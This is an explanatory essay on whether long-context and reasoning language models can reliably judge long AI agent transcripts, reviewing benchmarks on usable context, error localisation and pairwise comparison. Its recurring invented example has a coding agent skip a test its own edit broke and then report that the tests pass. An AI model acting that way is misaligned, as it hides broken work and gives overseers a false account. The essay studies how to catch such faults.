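# Whether long-context and reasoning models solve the problem of judging long agent transcripts

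## What judging a long transcript involves and what a solution would have to show

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It might search files, run commands or read web pages, and it uses each result to decide what to do next. Developers need to know whether an agent did its work properly. Checking the record of every run by hand costs too much, so many of them ask another language model, which researchers call a judge, to read the record and give a verdict.

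Judges tend to be less accurate on long transcripts than on short ones. That may have changed, because some models now accept a million tokens or more in one request, and many write out extended reasoning before they answer. If these two abilities together make judges as reliable on long transcripts as on short ones, developers can give them whole transcripts. If not, developers will have to keep splitting transcripts, summarising them or searching them for the relevant parts.

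### A run and its transcript

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. A program sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model either requests a tool call or writes a final message to the user. If it requests a call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model writes its final message.

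In an invented example, the staff of an online shop complain that the date filter on their orders page leaves out the last day of the month, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Instructions, tool list and request | 3,000 |
| 1 | Searches the code for the filter | File names and matching lines | 300 |
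| 2 | Opens the file that contains the filter | The file's contents | 2,500 |
| 3 | Changes "before the end date" to "on or before the end date" | Confirmation of the edit | 200 |
| 4 | Runs the tests | One failure: the monthly export uses the same filter and now counts some orders twice | 1,500 |
| 5 | Marks the failing test as one to skip | Confirmation of the edit | 200 |
| 6 | Runs the tests again | No failures | 250 |
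| End | Reports that the filter includes the last day and that the tests pass | | 50 |

The final message is true but incomplete. The orders page works, but the monthly export no longer does, and the agent has disabled the test that showed the export was broken.

A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, from the instructions to the last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "trace" or "trajectory", and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

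A token is the unit in which a model reads text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts it at roughly three quarters of an English word, so this transcript's 8,000 tokens correspond to about 6,000 words of prose. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. At the example's average of a little over 800 tokens a step, 300 steps would add about 250,000 tokens. When space in the window runs short, Codex replaces the earlier context with a condensed version and continues, a procedure engineers call compaction.

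A reasoning model generates tokens to work through a problem before it answers, and these tokens take up room in its context window. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. OpenAI recommends that developers start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A reasoning judge therefore has less room for the transcript than the size of its window suggests.

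### Forms of judging

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees one transcript and scores it, usually against a written rubric. To judge the example correctly, it would have to connect the failure at step 4, the skipped test at step 5 and the cheerful report at the end. A full read means giving the judge the whole transcript in one request. Splitting, summarising, pruning and searching the transcript are workarounds because they avoid a full read.

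A judge can also compare two transcripts of the same task and pick the better one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges this way in *Aligning Agents via Planning* and point out that two full transcripts double the load on the context. A million-token window can hold one run of 600,000 tokens but not two. They also had each judge read every pair in both orders, because judges often favour a candidate for its position. This bias can be large. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small Qwen model picked the better of two English texts 81.5% of the time but gave the same verdict in both orders on only 63% of the items. KC also proposes testing for a bias towards length by padding a good run with redundant steps and seeing whether the judge prefers the padded version.

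Developers who want to repair an agent need to know where it went wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had judges label every step of a transcript +1 (correct and useful), 0 (harmless but unproductive) or −1 (wrong or harmful), and compared the labels with those of human experts on 8,509 steps from 1,000 transcripts. Later steps that depend on a mistake are also labelled −1 until the agent corrects it. The labels are also used to test whether a judge can find the first error. The judge is counted as correct when its first −1 falls on the same step as the experts' first −1, or when neither has one. The best judge, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps but on the first error in only 65.8% of transcripts. The experts agreed with one another on 89.1% of steps, so a perfect score is not a realistic target for the step labels.

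The choice of which step counts as the first error is partly a convention. In the example, the edit at step 3 broke the export, the test output at step 4 revealed the damage, and the agent concealed it at step 5. *AgentAtlas* (2026) looks for the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. That is arguably step 5, since the agent could still have repaired its edit after the test failed. Fan and colleagues' scheme would probably start the −1 labels at step 3. Some judges also seem to name the step where an error surfaces instead of the decision that caused it. *AgentAtlas* offers this as a reason why scores rise so much when a prediction within one step of the right answer counts as correct.

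Exact-location scores can fall as transcripts get longer even if the judge examines each step as well as before, because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess at the faulty step is right one time in six in the example and one time in 300 in a 300-step run.

### Measuring a judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct label, and it means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. Guessing between two transcripts scores 50%, so the best judge in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which averaged 70%, was 20 points above chance. For verdicts on single transcripts, the baseline depends on how many of the runs are sound. If 95 runs in 100 are sound, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but misses all five faulty runs. Agreement with human raters is often cited in a judge's favour, but it has a related weakness. *Catching One in Five* (2026)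 notes that studies of agreement test whether a judge ranks as people do and don't establish what it misses.

It is better to report both recall (the share of faulty runs that the judge flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound runs that it flags). Recall alone can be badly misleading, as a 2026 experiment shows.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk that handles refund requests. A script handles each request correctly in six steps. A second program then makes a single edit to a correct run and replays it, so the type and location of every fault are known. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Four of these types leave the agent's final reply identical to the one in the correct run. For example, an agent that pays the right refund without the required eligibility check sends the customer the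 same message as one that checked.

Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only the request and the final reply. On the four types of fault that never reach the reply, its recall ran from 34% to 76%. It cannot have detected any of them, because the text it read was identical to the text from the clean run. The measure that exposes this is paired discrimination:

Δ = (flag rate on faulty runs) − (flag rate on the clean runs they came from)

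Δ was zero for these faults. Their apparent recall came from the judge's tendency to flag refunds. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed order. Recall was therefore highest for the types of fault that can occur only where a refund is due.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall can mislead if the runs are not paired. The judge's false-alarm rate over all clean runs was 33%, so subtracting it from the 76% recall would have shown 43 points of skill that the judge did not have. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, but discrimination stayed at zero.

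The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of the faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, a Δ of +1.00. The instructions accounted for part of this, because the model reached +0.69 when it saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts, so it had a recall of 99% but did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

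Most of these rates come from one artificial support desk and two small models, so there is no reason to expect the same rates from a frontier model reading a real coding run. The exception is the zero, which applies to any judge that reads only the request and the reply. The method of subtracting the false-alarm rate on matched correct answers from the catch rate also carries over, and *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores reviewers the same way.

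### Three problems that look alike

The complaint that judges cannot cope with long transcripts covers three different difficulties, each with its own remedy.

Sometimes a transcript is too long for the judge's context window. However capable the judge is, it then needs a larger window or a workaround. OpenAI advises shortening, dividing or summarising oversized inputs. Compaction makes oversized transcripts more likely, since an agent that repeatedly condenses its context can produce a transcript several times longer than its own window.

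In other cases the transcript fits in the context window, but accuracy still falls with length. The accuracy gap is the difference between a judge's accuracy on short transcripts and on long ones. A model's usable context is the longest input at which it still reaches a stated accuracy on a stated task, and this may be much shorter than the window. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs as successes in the shortest third of the transcripts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues add that these figures do not show that length alone causes the drop.

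Their caution is warranted, because some judgements are hard at any length. One fault in Mohammadi's study adds an invented promise to the reply, such as a courier who will collect the item tomorrow. The step-checking judge was given the whole six-step run and missed 41 of 50 such promises. It caught one wording, an apology voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 cases. A longer context window would not help such a judge. A stronger model might well catch more of the promises, but that improvement in judging would be little evidence that it could handle long transcripts.

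In ordinary collections of transcripts, longer ones tend to come from harder tasks and contain more mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that failed runs on GAIA, a set of research questions, averaged 7.8 steps, while successful ones averaged 4.0. Failed runs were also longer in two of their three other task sets. Simply comparing a judge's performance on short and long transcripts therefore cannot show whether it struggles with the length, the difficulty of the task or the number of mistakes.

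### The optimistic argument and the opposing claim

The case that long windows and reasoning have solved the problem rests on four premises.

1. The whole transcript fits in the judge's context window, with room left for instructions and reasoning.
2. The judge can use everything that fits, so that its usable context is as long as its window.
3. Judging a transcript takes nothing beyond the ability to use a long input.
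4. Reasoning at length repairs whatever shortfall remains.

If all of this is true, the accuracy gap has closed and workarounds are unnecessary. The appeal to reasoning is partly a fallback, because a model's imperfect use of long inputs matters less if reasoning corrects enough of the resulting errors.

Counting tokens shows whether a transcript fits in a model's context window. Testing whether the model can use everything that fits requires an experiment that holds the task fixed and varies only the amount of surrounding text. If accuracy stayed flat up to the window's limit, that would support the premise that the model can, and an early decline would count against it. Finding one planted sentence in a long document is weak evidence either way, because a fault in a transcript often lies in the relation between distant steps. Wang and colleagues describe judges that rewarded an agent for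 completing the user's original plan after the user had changed the request, and judges that overlooked a final safety violation because it followed a series of harmless turns. If models that handle long documents well judge transcripts of the same length just as well, judging probably takes no further skill. If they do much worse on the transcripts, that would suggest it does.

To test the claim about reasoning, researchers need the same model to judge the same transcripts with and without reasoning, at several lengths. If reasoning helped equally on short and long transcripts, the judge would be better overall, but the gap in performance between short and long would remain. Recall alone can be misleading because a longer transcript gives the judge more places to raise an alarm. Recall can therefore rise with length even if the judge gets no better at detecting faults. In the cleanest design,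 researchers would plant the same fault in a short and a long version of one run, then subtract the flag rate on each clean version from the flag rate on the matching faulty one.

The opposing claim is that agent transcripts are growing faster than the context a judge can use, so splitting, summarising and searching them will always be necessary. Because this claim is about growth rates, neither a very long transcript nor an accuracy gap in current judges can establish it. It needs measurements of transcript length and usable context over the same years, showing that transcripts are longer and that the gap is widening. Evidence that usable context grows at least as fast would undermine the claim, as would agents that finish the same work in fewer tokens.

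For workarounds to be necessary, they must also be better than the full read they replace. If a summary of the example leaves out the skipped test, the judge has no evidence of it, like Mohammadi's reply-only model. If a stronger model's full read beats splitting and summarising at the lengths developers encounter, transcripts could keep growing for years without making workarounds necessary.

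## How much of a context window a model can use

The second premise of the optimistic argument is that a judge can use everything that fits in its context window. Mai and Attia (2025) note in *HELM Long Context* that some early long-context models failed even at the simple task of finding one sentence planted in a long text.

### Measuring usable context

Let a(n) be the share of questions of a given kind that a model answers correctly when the input is n tokens long. If a developer needs an accuracy of at least θ, the model's usable context is the greatest length N up to which accuracy never drops below that mark:

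L(θ) = max { N : a(n) ≥ θ for every n ≤ N }

The amount of context a model can use therefore depends on the kind of question and the pass mark, and it can vary widely.

A test called GraphWalks gives an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of one underlying model, uses it to measure long context. The prompt holds a long list of links between nodes with meaningless names. In the version called Parents, the model must name every node that links directly to a given node. In BFS, short for breadth-first search, it starts at one node and must name the nodes a set number of links away, so each lookup depends on the one before. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found. The website Agentpedia gives these scores from the card:

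| Model | BFS, 256,000 tokens | BFS, 1 million | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |

If the BFS score falls linearly with the logarithm of length between the two lengths, Mythos 5 stays above 80 until just short of a million tokens, but above 90 only until about 300,000. Opus 4.8 would fall below 80 at about 400,000. On Parents, Mythos 5 still scores far above 90 at a million tokens. Its usable context is therefore about 300,000 tokens or the whole million-token window, depending on the task and how many errors the developer can tolerate.

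According to another summary of the card, on jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 used reasoning at its maximum effort setting, and its scores are averages of five trials. Its BFS score still fell by almost 12 points between the two lengths.

*LOCA-bench* (2026) measures how agents' accuracy changes as their context gets longer. The task stays the same, but the environment the agent has to search gets bigger, for instance with more courses on a teaching site. The benchmark has seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so the largest covers only about a quarter of a one-million-token window.

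### Growth up to the middle of 2025

The best-known figures on growth come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. From May 2023 to June 2025, the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year. On two long-context benchmarks, L(80%), the input length at which top models reached 80% accuracy, rose more than 250-fold in the last nine months of that period.

| Model | Release | Context window | Length at 80% accuracy | Share of window |
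|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

The size of a model's context window is almost no help in predicting how long an input the model can use. Llama 4 Scout had the largest window in the data but one of the shortest 80% lengths among the models released that spring. OpenAI's o3 had a window one fiftieth as large but kept its accuracy over an input 270 times as long.

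The 250-fold rise is less certain than the window sizes. The best model of September 2024 reached 80% at 6,855 tokens and the best of June 2025 at 876,930, a 128-fold rise. Epoch AI's higher figure presumably comes from a trend line through several leading models. Much of the rise also comes from one release, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, the longest input at which a model reached 80% is about 142,000 tokens, for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rise is 21-fold.

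The figures also vary widely across successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro: 122,505 tokens for the experimental version of March 2025, 13,643 for the April preview, 25,747 for the May version and 876,930 for the June version. The first two both have 25 March in their model names. If they are the same model or close to it, the ninefold difference between them is mostly noise.

Estimates of usable context length are unstable because accuracy often falls slowly as length increases. If accuracy falls by b points for every tenfold increase in length, an error of e points in measuring it changes the estimated length by a factor of 10^(e/b). A 5-point error therefore changes the estimate tenfold when b is 5, but only by a factor of 1.8 when b is 20. Real improvements can have the same effect. A model that becomes 5 points more accurate at every length can appear to have ten times the usable context,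 though a developer would notice only somewhat fewer mistakes.

At the bottom of the scale, Epoch AI's data give Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, an 80% length of 30 tokens. That is about two lines of text, and no test of long documents uses prompts that short. Figures this low almost certainly come from extending a fitted curve well below the lengths tested, and Llama 4 Scout's 464 tokens may too. They suggest only that the model scored below 80% at every length tested.

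Some models appear twice in the data, once with the suffix "8k", which seems to mean a budget of 8,000 tokens for reasoning. Their 80% lengths are four to eight times as long with the suffix as without it. Claude Opus 4's, for example, rises from 2,530 tokens to 10,562. This is consistent with reasoning helping on long inputs, although a modest gain in accuracy could produce an increase that large.

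### Windows and scores in late 2026

Context windows have not kept growing 30-fold a year. Llama 4 Scout had a window of ten million tokens in April 2025, and so did Fern 0.1, which the AI company Mirendil launched in October 2026. At 30-fold a year, ten million would have grown to about two billion by late that month. The strongest general models have much smaller windows. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks Anthropic's model, released in November 2026, first on the testing company's intelligence index and lists its window as one million tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million in 2024.

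Researchers sometimes disregard advertised context windows. Meta released Llama 4 Scout with a ten-million-token window in April 2025, but in August 2026 *Context as an Environment* described conversation histories of that length as too long for current models to take in directly.

Two recent models are designed for very long inputs, and their makers mention agent histories among the uses. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window of four million tokens on 2 December. Most language models compare each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the input roughly quadruples this part of the work. Savant selects which positions each token attends to based on the content of the text, and the work grows in proportion to the length. The company says Savant takes 45 seconds to produce the first token of its answer when the input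 is four million tokens long.

Savant scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing (following a chain of references), aggregation and question answering (Mai and Attia). This is by far the best published evidence that a model can use several million tokens for any task. But the score is an average, so strong retrieval could easily hide a moderate weakness in tracing or aggregation. A judge needs those two abilities more than retrieval.

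Subquadratic also reports 84.5% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents. AA-LCR's documents run from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to the list of tests that accompanies Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a medical benchmark. The longest is a fortieth of Savant's window. Several rivals score nearly as well, including GPT-6 Luna at 84.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 82.2%. Several current models can therefore score above 80% on a fairly demanding kind of reading at these lengths. That is progress since 2024, but it doesn't show that they would do as well at a million tokens.

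Fern's window is larger still, at ten million tokens, which Mirendil (2026) describes as enough for days of an agent's work. According to a Chinese news report on the launch, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026), the window holds from dozens to more than a hundred complete agent runs without splitting them, and reviewing such runs is one of its intended uses. Those numbers imply runs of between 100,000 and a few hundred thousand tokens each. Many would fit individually in a million-token window, so Fern's extra room mostly lets a developer ask about many runs at once, such as whether the same mistake keeps recurring. At launch, Mirendil had used RULER to confirm that the long window basically worked, and it promised full long-context results later. Until those results are available, Fern is evidence for the first premise, that transcripts fit, but provides little evidence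 about the second.

Anthropic changed what it reports under long context in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included ProgramBench, a test that the June card had kept out of its long-context section. Readers therefore can't follow one measure from the June card to the September one. The GraphWalks scores for Mythos 5 are six months old, and Fable 5.2 may well do better.

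A model that can work on a long task can't necessarily read the whole record of it at once. Anthropic writes that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Its context window is one million tokens, so it cannot have had all that text in view together. An agent can work this way because it decides what to write down as it goes. A judge that worked from notes would be using them to get around its context limit.

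### From finding one fact to checking everything

Much of the disagreement about long context comes from treating reading as one skill. The table below orders reading tasks by how much of the text the reader has to take into account. Its right-hand column uses the earlier example of an invented coding agent that fixed a date filter, broke the monthly export and then skipped the test that had exposed the damage.

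| What the reader must do | Published tests | A question about the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | Needle in a haystack | Did the agent run the tests? |
| Connect several facts | GraphWalks BFS; RULER's multi-hop tracing | Was the skipped test failing because of the agent's own edit? |
| Check or count everything | RULER's aggregation tasks | Did the agent break any rule at any step? |

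Many models now score almost perfectly on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which requires finding one sentence planted in a long text. Chroma, a database company, warns against concluding that these models handle every long-context task equally well, because the question usually shares wording with the planted sentence and the model can find it by matching words. A model judging an agent transcript can seldom rely on this. When the rubric question is whether the agent concealed a problem, the word "concealed" will not appear next to the edit that marks a test to be skipped.

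Long transcripts also contain many near-repetitions, which make even a simple lookup harder. An agent may run the same tests forty times, and only the last result shows whether the work is sound. OpenAI-MRCR, one of the five tasks Mai and Attia chose for their leaderboard, tests a similar skill. The model is given a long conversation containing several almost identical requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one.

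Most faults that matter to a developer need at least the second kind of reading. Skipping the test is harmless if the developer asked the agent to skip it, but damning if the test had just failed because of the agent's edit. Faults of omission are harder to detect because no single step shows them. Mohammadi's support agents, for example, sometimes paid a refund without the required eligibility check. The missing check is easy to notice in a six-step run, but in a 300-step run a judge has to rule out every point before the refund where the check could have happened.

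A judge can reject a run and stop reading once it confirms one fault, but to approve the run it has to be satisfied that there is no fault anywhere, which is the third kind of reading. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, whatever the length of the transcript, and these errors are independent, it would clear a sound six-step run 94% of the time and a sound 300-step run 5% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would clear the 300-step run 74% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that verdicts on whole transcripts can get worse with length even when the judge reads the last step as accurately as the first.

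A detailed rubric can make a transcript easier to judge by replacing an open search for faults with a list of specific questions. Some of these will be simple lookups, for which a model may already be able to use almost all of a million-token window. Others, such as whether the agent ever opened a file it shouldn't have, still require checking the whole transcript, however precisely the developer words them.

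### Questions about agent logs

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about the logs of other agents' runs, which is closer to judging than reading documents is. The logs come from a guessing game in which the environment hides one item from a known set. In each round, the agent calls a search tool, reads the result and makes a guess. The environment then compares the guess with the hidden item attribute by attribute, for example by confirming a type or indicating that a number should be higher. A program plays out the rounds by fixed rules, so the right answer to every question is known. The logs range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, with 800 questions at each length. Some questions require counting how often something occurs in the feedback, some require finding duplicates in the search results, and one type requires combining all the clues to name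 the hidden item.

Scores fell as context length increased, but at very different rates across models. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 up to two million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 started well but declined markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, falling below 40 and 30 respectively at a million. The open-weight models were close to zero by then. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are surely out of date, though the pattern within a single length is likely to last longer.

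To look at that pattern, Fang and colleagues varied how the logs spread their content while keeping the total length comparable. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the items that match every condition, and it takes hundreds of short rounds to fill the log. In the verbose format, it returns a complete list for each condition, so there are fewer rounds with much more text in each. The researchers also calculated how many tokens a model has to go through to gather the evidence for one answer, which they call adequate context length. GPT-4.1 scored as follows on logs of 128,000 tokens:

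| Log format | Where the answer lies | Tokens needed for the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

With the total length held constant, accuracy fell steadily from 68% to 25% as the answers needed more text. Fang and colleagues say the amount of text needed drives the decline, but four averages can't establish that, because questions about search results differ from questions about feedback in other ways too. Search results, for example, are dense, machine-written lists. The two rows about feedback make a fairer comparison because the questions are of the same kind. In those rows, packing the log into fewer rounds raised accuracy by 21 points, even though the bulky search results were irrelevant to the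 answers. GPT-4.1 seems to have been better at skipping a few large blocks of irrelevant text than at tracking a state that changed over hundreds of short rounds.

This makes a transcript's token count a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. A transcript in which the agent opened a few enormous files may be easier to judge than one of equal length with hundreds of small edits, unless the fault is inside one of the files. It also suggests why length should hurt judging more than ordinary lookups. Approving a run requires the whole transcript, while the text needed to answer a lookup stays about the same size as the transcript grows.

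Familiar content may also raise a model's score. Half of the settings use Pokémon characters, which are well covered in training data. In the other half, Fang and colleagues replaced every name and attribute with a code. On the questions that combine all the clues, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter logs with real names, while nearly every model scored close to zero with the codes. Real transcripts fall between the two, since they contain well-known commands and libraries but also order numbers, file paths and variable names that mean nothing outside the run.

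The researchers also tested four memory systems that store the log outside the prompt and retrieve parts of it, all built on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. At most log lengths, the model did better without a memory system, reading the log in its prompt. One memory system had a slight lead at 32,000 tokens but lost it as the logs grew. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the game, in which every earlier clue may be needed, so a system that retrieves only some of the clues breaks the chain of deduction. Retrieval would do much better on a task in which a single passage decides the answer.

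### Completeness in long medical records

MLCR-AA, which the company Wisedocs created and Artificial Analysis runs, tests whether current models can synthesize long, fragmented medical records into what a professional reviewing an insurance claim would need. A response passes only if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. Judging an agent transcript is similar, because the judge has to work out what matters in a record somebody else produced, and one omission can invalidate the result.

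Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at 41.7%. Subquadratic reports that Sonnet 5.5 scores 82.2% on AA-LCR, where the questions have definite answers and the documents go up to 100,000 tokens. Length may not explain the difference, since deciding what a complete review should mention is hard even with a short record. Still, the comparison confirms that a model's score on one long-context test is a poor guide to its score on another.

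Artificial Analysis also scores completeness and accuracy separately. Sonnet 5.5 has the highest completeness score, 64.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy score, 98.9%. GPT-6.2 Sol is not among the top three on pass rate, so it passes at most 41.7% of the time. Because its accuracy is so high, most of its failures are probably omissions. If both of Sonnet 5.5's scores count the same responses, 23% of its responses were complete but contradicted the record somewhere, which is more than a third of its complete responses.

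A judge of transcripts can fail in the same two ways, by missing faults or by reporting faults in sound runs. No model on MLCR-AA passes even half the time, though several exceed 95% on accuracy alone. This suggests that current models are much better at avoiding false statements about a long record than at noticing everything in it that matters.

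## How judge accuracy changes as transcripts get longer

A model can read a long transcript well and still judge it badly. Only a few experiments report judges' accuracy at different lengths, and the judge's task differs between them. In one, the judge lists every error in a transcript. In another, it chooses between two transcripts, and in a third, between two answers about a long text.

### Listing every error

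The oldest of these tests, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, May 2025), uses 148 transcripts, 117 from agents answering GAIA research questions and 31 from a coding agent working on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from GitHub projects. Four annotators with experience in software engineering marked 841 errors in them. Each transcript is divided into spans, each of which records one action, such as a model call or a tool call. The judge reads the whole transcript and lists the errors, assigning each to one of about 20 categories and identifying the span where it occurred. An error counts towards joint accuracy only if both the category and the span are right.

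The GAIA transcripts average 287,000 tokens by GPT-4.1's tokenizer, and the longest has 7.5 million. The SWE-bench coding transcripts average 617,000, and the shortest has 120,000. Three of the eight judges (o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) could not process the coding set because it exceeded their context windows. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a joint accuracy of 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Deshpande and colleagues report its combined score as 11%. GPT-4.1 has a million-token window but did not correctly locate any of the coding errors.

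Judges tended to be less accurate on longer transcripts. The correlation between transcript length and location accuracy was −0.38, so length statistically accounts for about 14% of the variation in location accuracy.

The token counts probably overstate how much there is to read. A transcript has only 13 spans on average, or roughly 27,000 tokens per span. Tracing software often stores the full prompt with every model call, and an agent's prompt repeats everything before it, so the same text probably appears many times in one file. The annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each transcript, which is too little time to read the 215,000 words that an average GAIA transcript would amount to as prose.

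Two groups have since tested newer models on the same task, giving them the full transcript to read. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested three frontier models in May. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 in October. The table shows the judge with the best joint accuracy on GAIA from each round of tests, with all scores out of 100. The category score is an F1 score for naming the kinds of error in a transcript, wherever they occur.

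| Judge | GAIA: category | GAIA: location | GAIA: both | SWE-bench: category | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 39 | 55 | 18 | 15 | 24 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (May 2026) | 43 | 29 | 15 | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (October 2026) | 46 | 55 | 22 | 47 | 21 | 4 |

Over 17 months, the best full read rose from 18% to 22% on GAIA and did not improve on the coding transcripts. The dip in the middle row may be partly due to the scoring. Madvil and colleagues define location and joint accuracy as the share of the judge's reported errors that match a label, whereas Sanayei and colleagues use the share of labelled errors that the judge finds. The first definition favours judges that report only the errors they are sure of, and the second favours judges that report everything suspicious, so small differences between the rows mean little. But no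 full read in any of the three rounds exceeded 5% joint accuracy on the coding transcripts.

Madvil and colleagues had to leave out 23% to 29% of the coding transcripts, depending on the model, because they were still too long for the context window. GPT-5.4's joint accuracy of 1% therefore covers only the transcripts that fit.

The category score on SWE-bench did rise, from 15 to about 50. Madvil and colleagues conclude that judges given the whole transcript can recognise what kinds of error it contains but struggle to match them to particular spans. That may be too generous, because a judge could score well just by naming common categories. If a category occurs in half the transcripts, a judge that names it every time without reading anything gets an F1 score of 67 for it. Two categories, formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, make up 42% of all the errors in TRAIL.

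The labels are also flawed. In one GAIA transcript, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call at steps 4 and 5 but the model call at steps 6 and 7, although the mistake was the same. A judge that consistently blamed the model would lose half of these points. Some categories also overlap, and one span is labeled both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" for the same skipped search. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so they have an interest in showing that simple full reads fail, but these examples are specific enough to check. The labeling faults make a perfect joint score impossible, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22% on GAIA and 4% on the longer coding transcripts, unless the coding labels are much worse.

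Pinpointing errors is also hard in runs of modest length. Fan and colleagues' best judge often missed the first error in runs that averaged fewer than nine steps. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the best method found the critical error in 24% of coding runs, which averaged 120 steps.

### Choosing between two transcripts

Plan-RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, is a benchmark of 1,171 transcript pairs. Both transcripts in a pair start from the same request and set of tools. Judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell the most for language models that read both transcripts in one prompt. It declined more gradually for scalar reward models, which read one transcript at a time and give it a numerical score.

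Wang and colleagues think the doubled input is the likely cause. If a(n) is a judge's accuracy on an input of n tokens, a judge that scores n-token transcripts one at a time has an accuracy of a(n), while one that compares two of them has an accuracy of about a(2n). Two 20,000-token transcripts might each be easy to read alone, but together they exceed 32,000 tokens.

Comparing also adds work that scoring doesn't, because the judge has to read two similar records of the same task and remember which agent did what. Wang and colleagues made some of the losing transcripts by changing a few of the agent's messages in a good run without changing any tool calls. The deciding difference in these cases may be a sentence or two among thousands of tokens of matching tool output.

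Having more text to read should pull a judge's accuracy down towards 50%, but it doesn't explain scores below that. Each language model saw every pair in both orders, so one that ignored the content or always chose the first transcript would score exactly 50%. To score lower, a judge has to prefer the worse transcript fairly often. One possible reason is that judges favour visible effort, since Wang and colleagues found that they often rewarded agents for unnecessary tool calls. The longest losing transcript in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens and the longest winning one has 17,847. So in at least one very long pair, the worse run is far longer than the better one, and a judge that favours effort would tend to choose the longer run.

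The low accuracy above 32,000 tokens could also be due to chance, because that group must be small. No single transcript is that long, so the length must be the combined length of a pair, and no pair can exceed about 47,000 tokens. Even in the task group with the longest transcripts, the average pair has only about 13,000. If the group above 32,000 tokens had 20 pairs, a judge guessing at random would score 40% or lower a quarter of the time.

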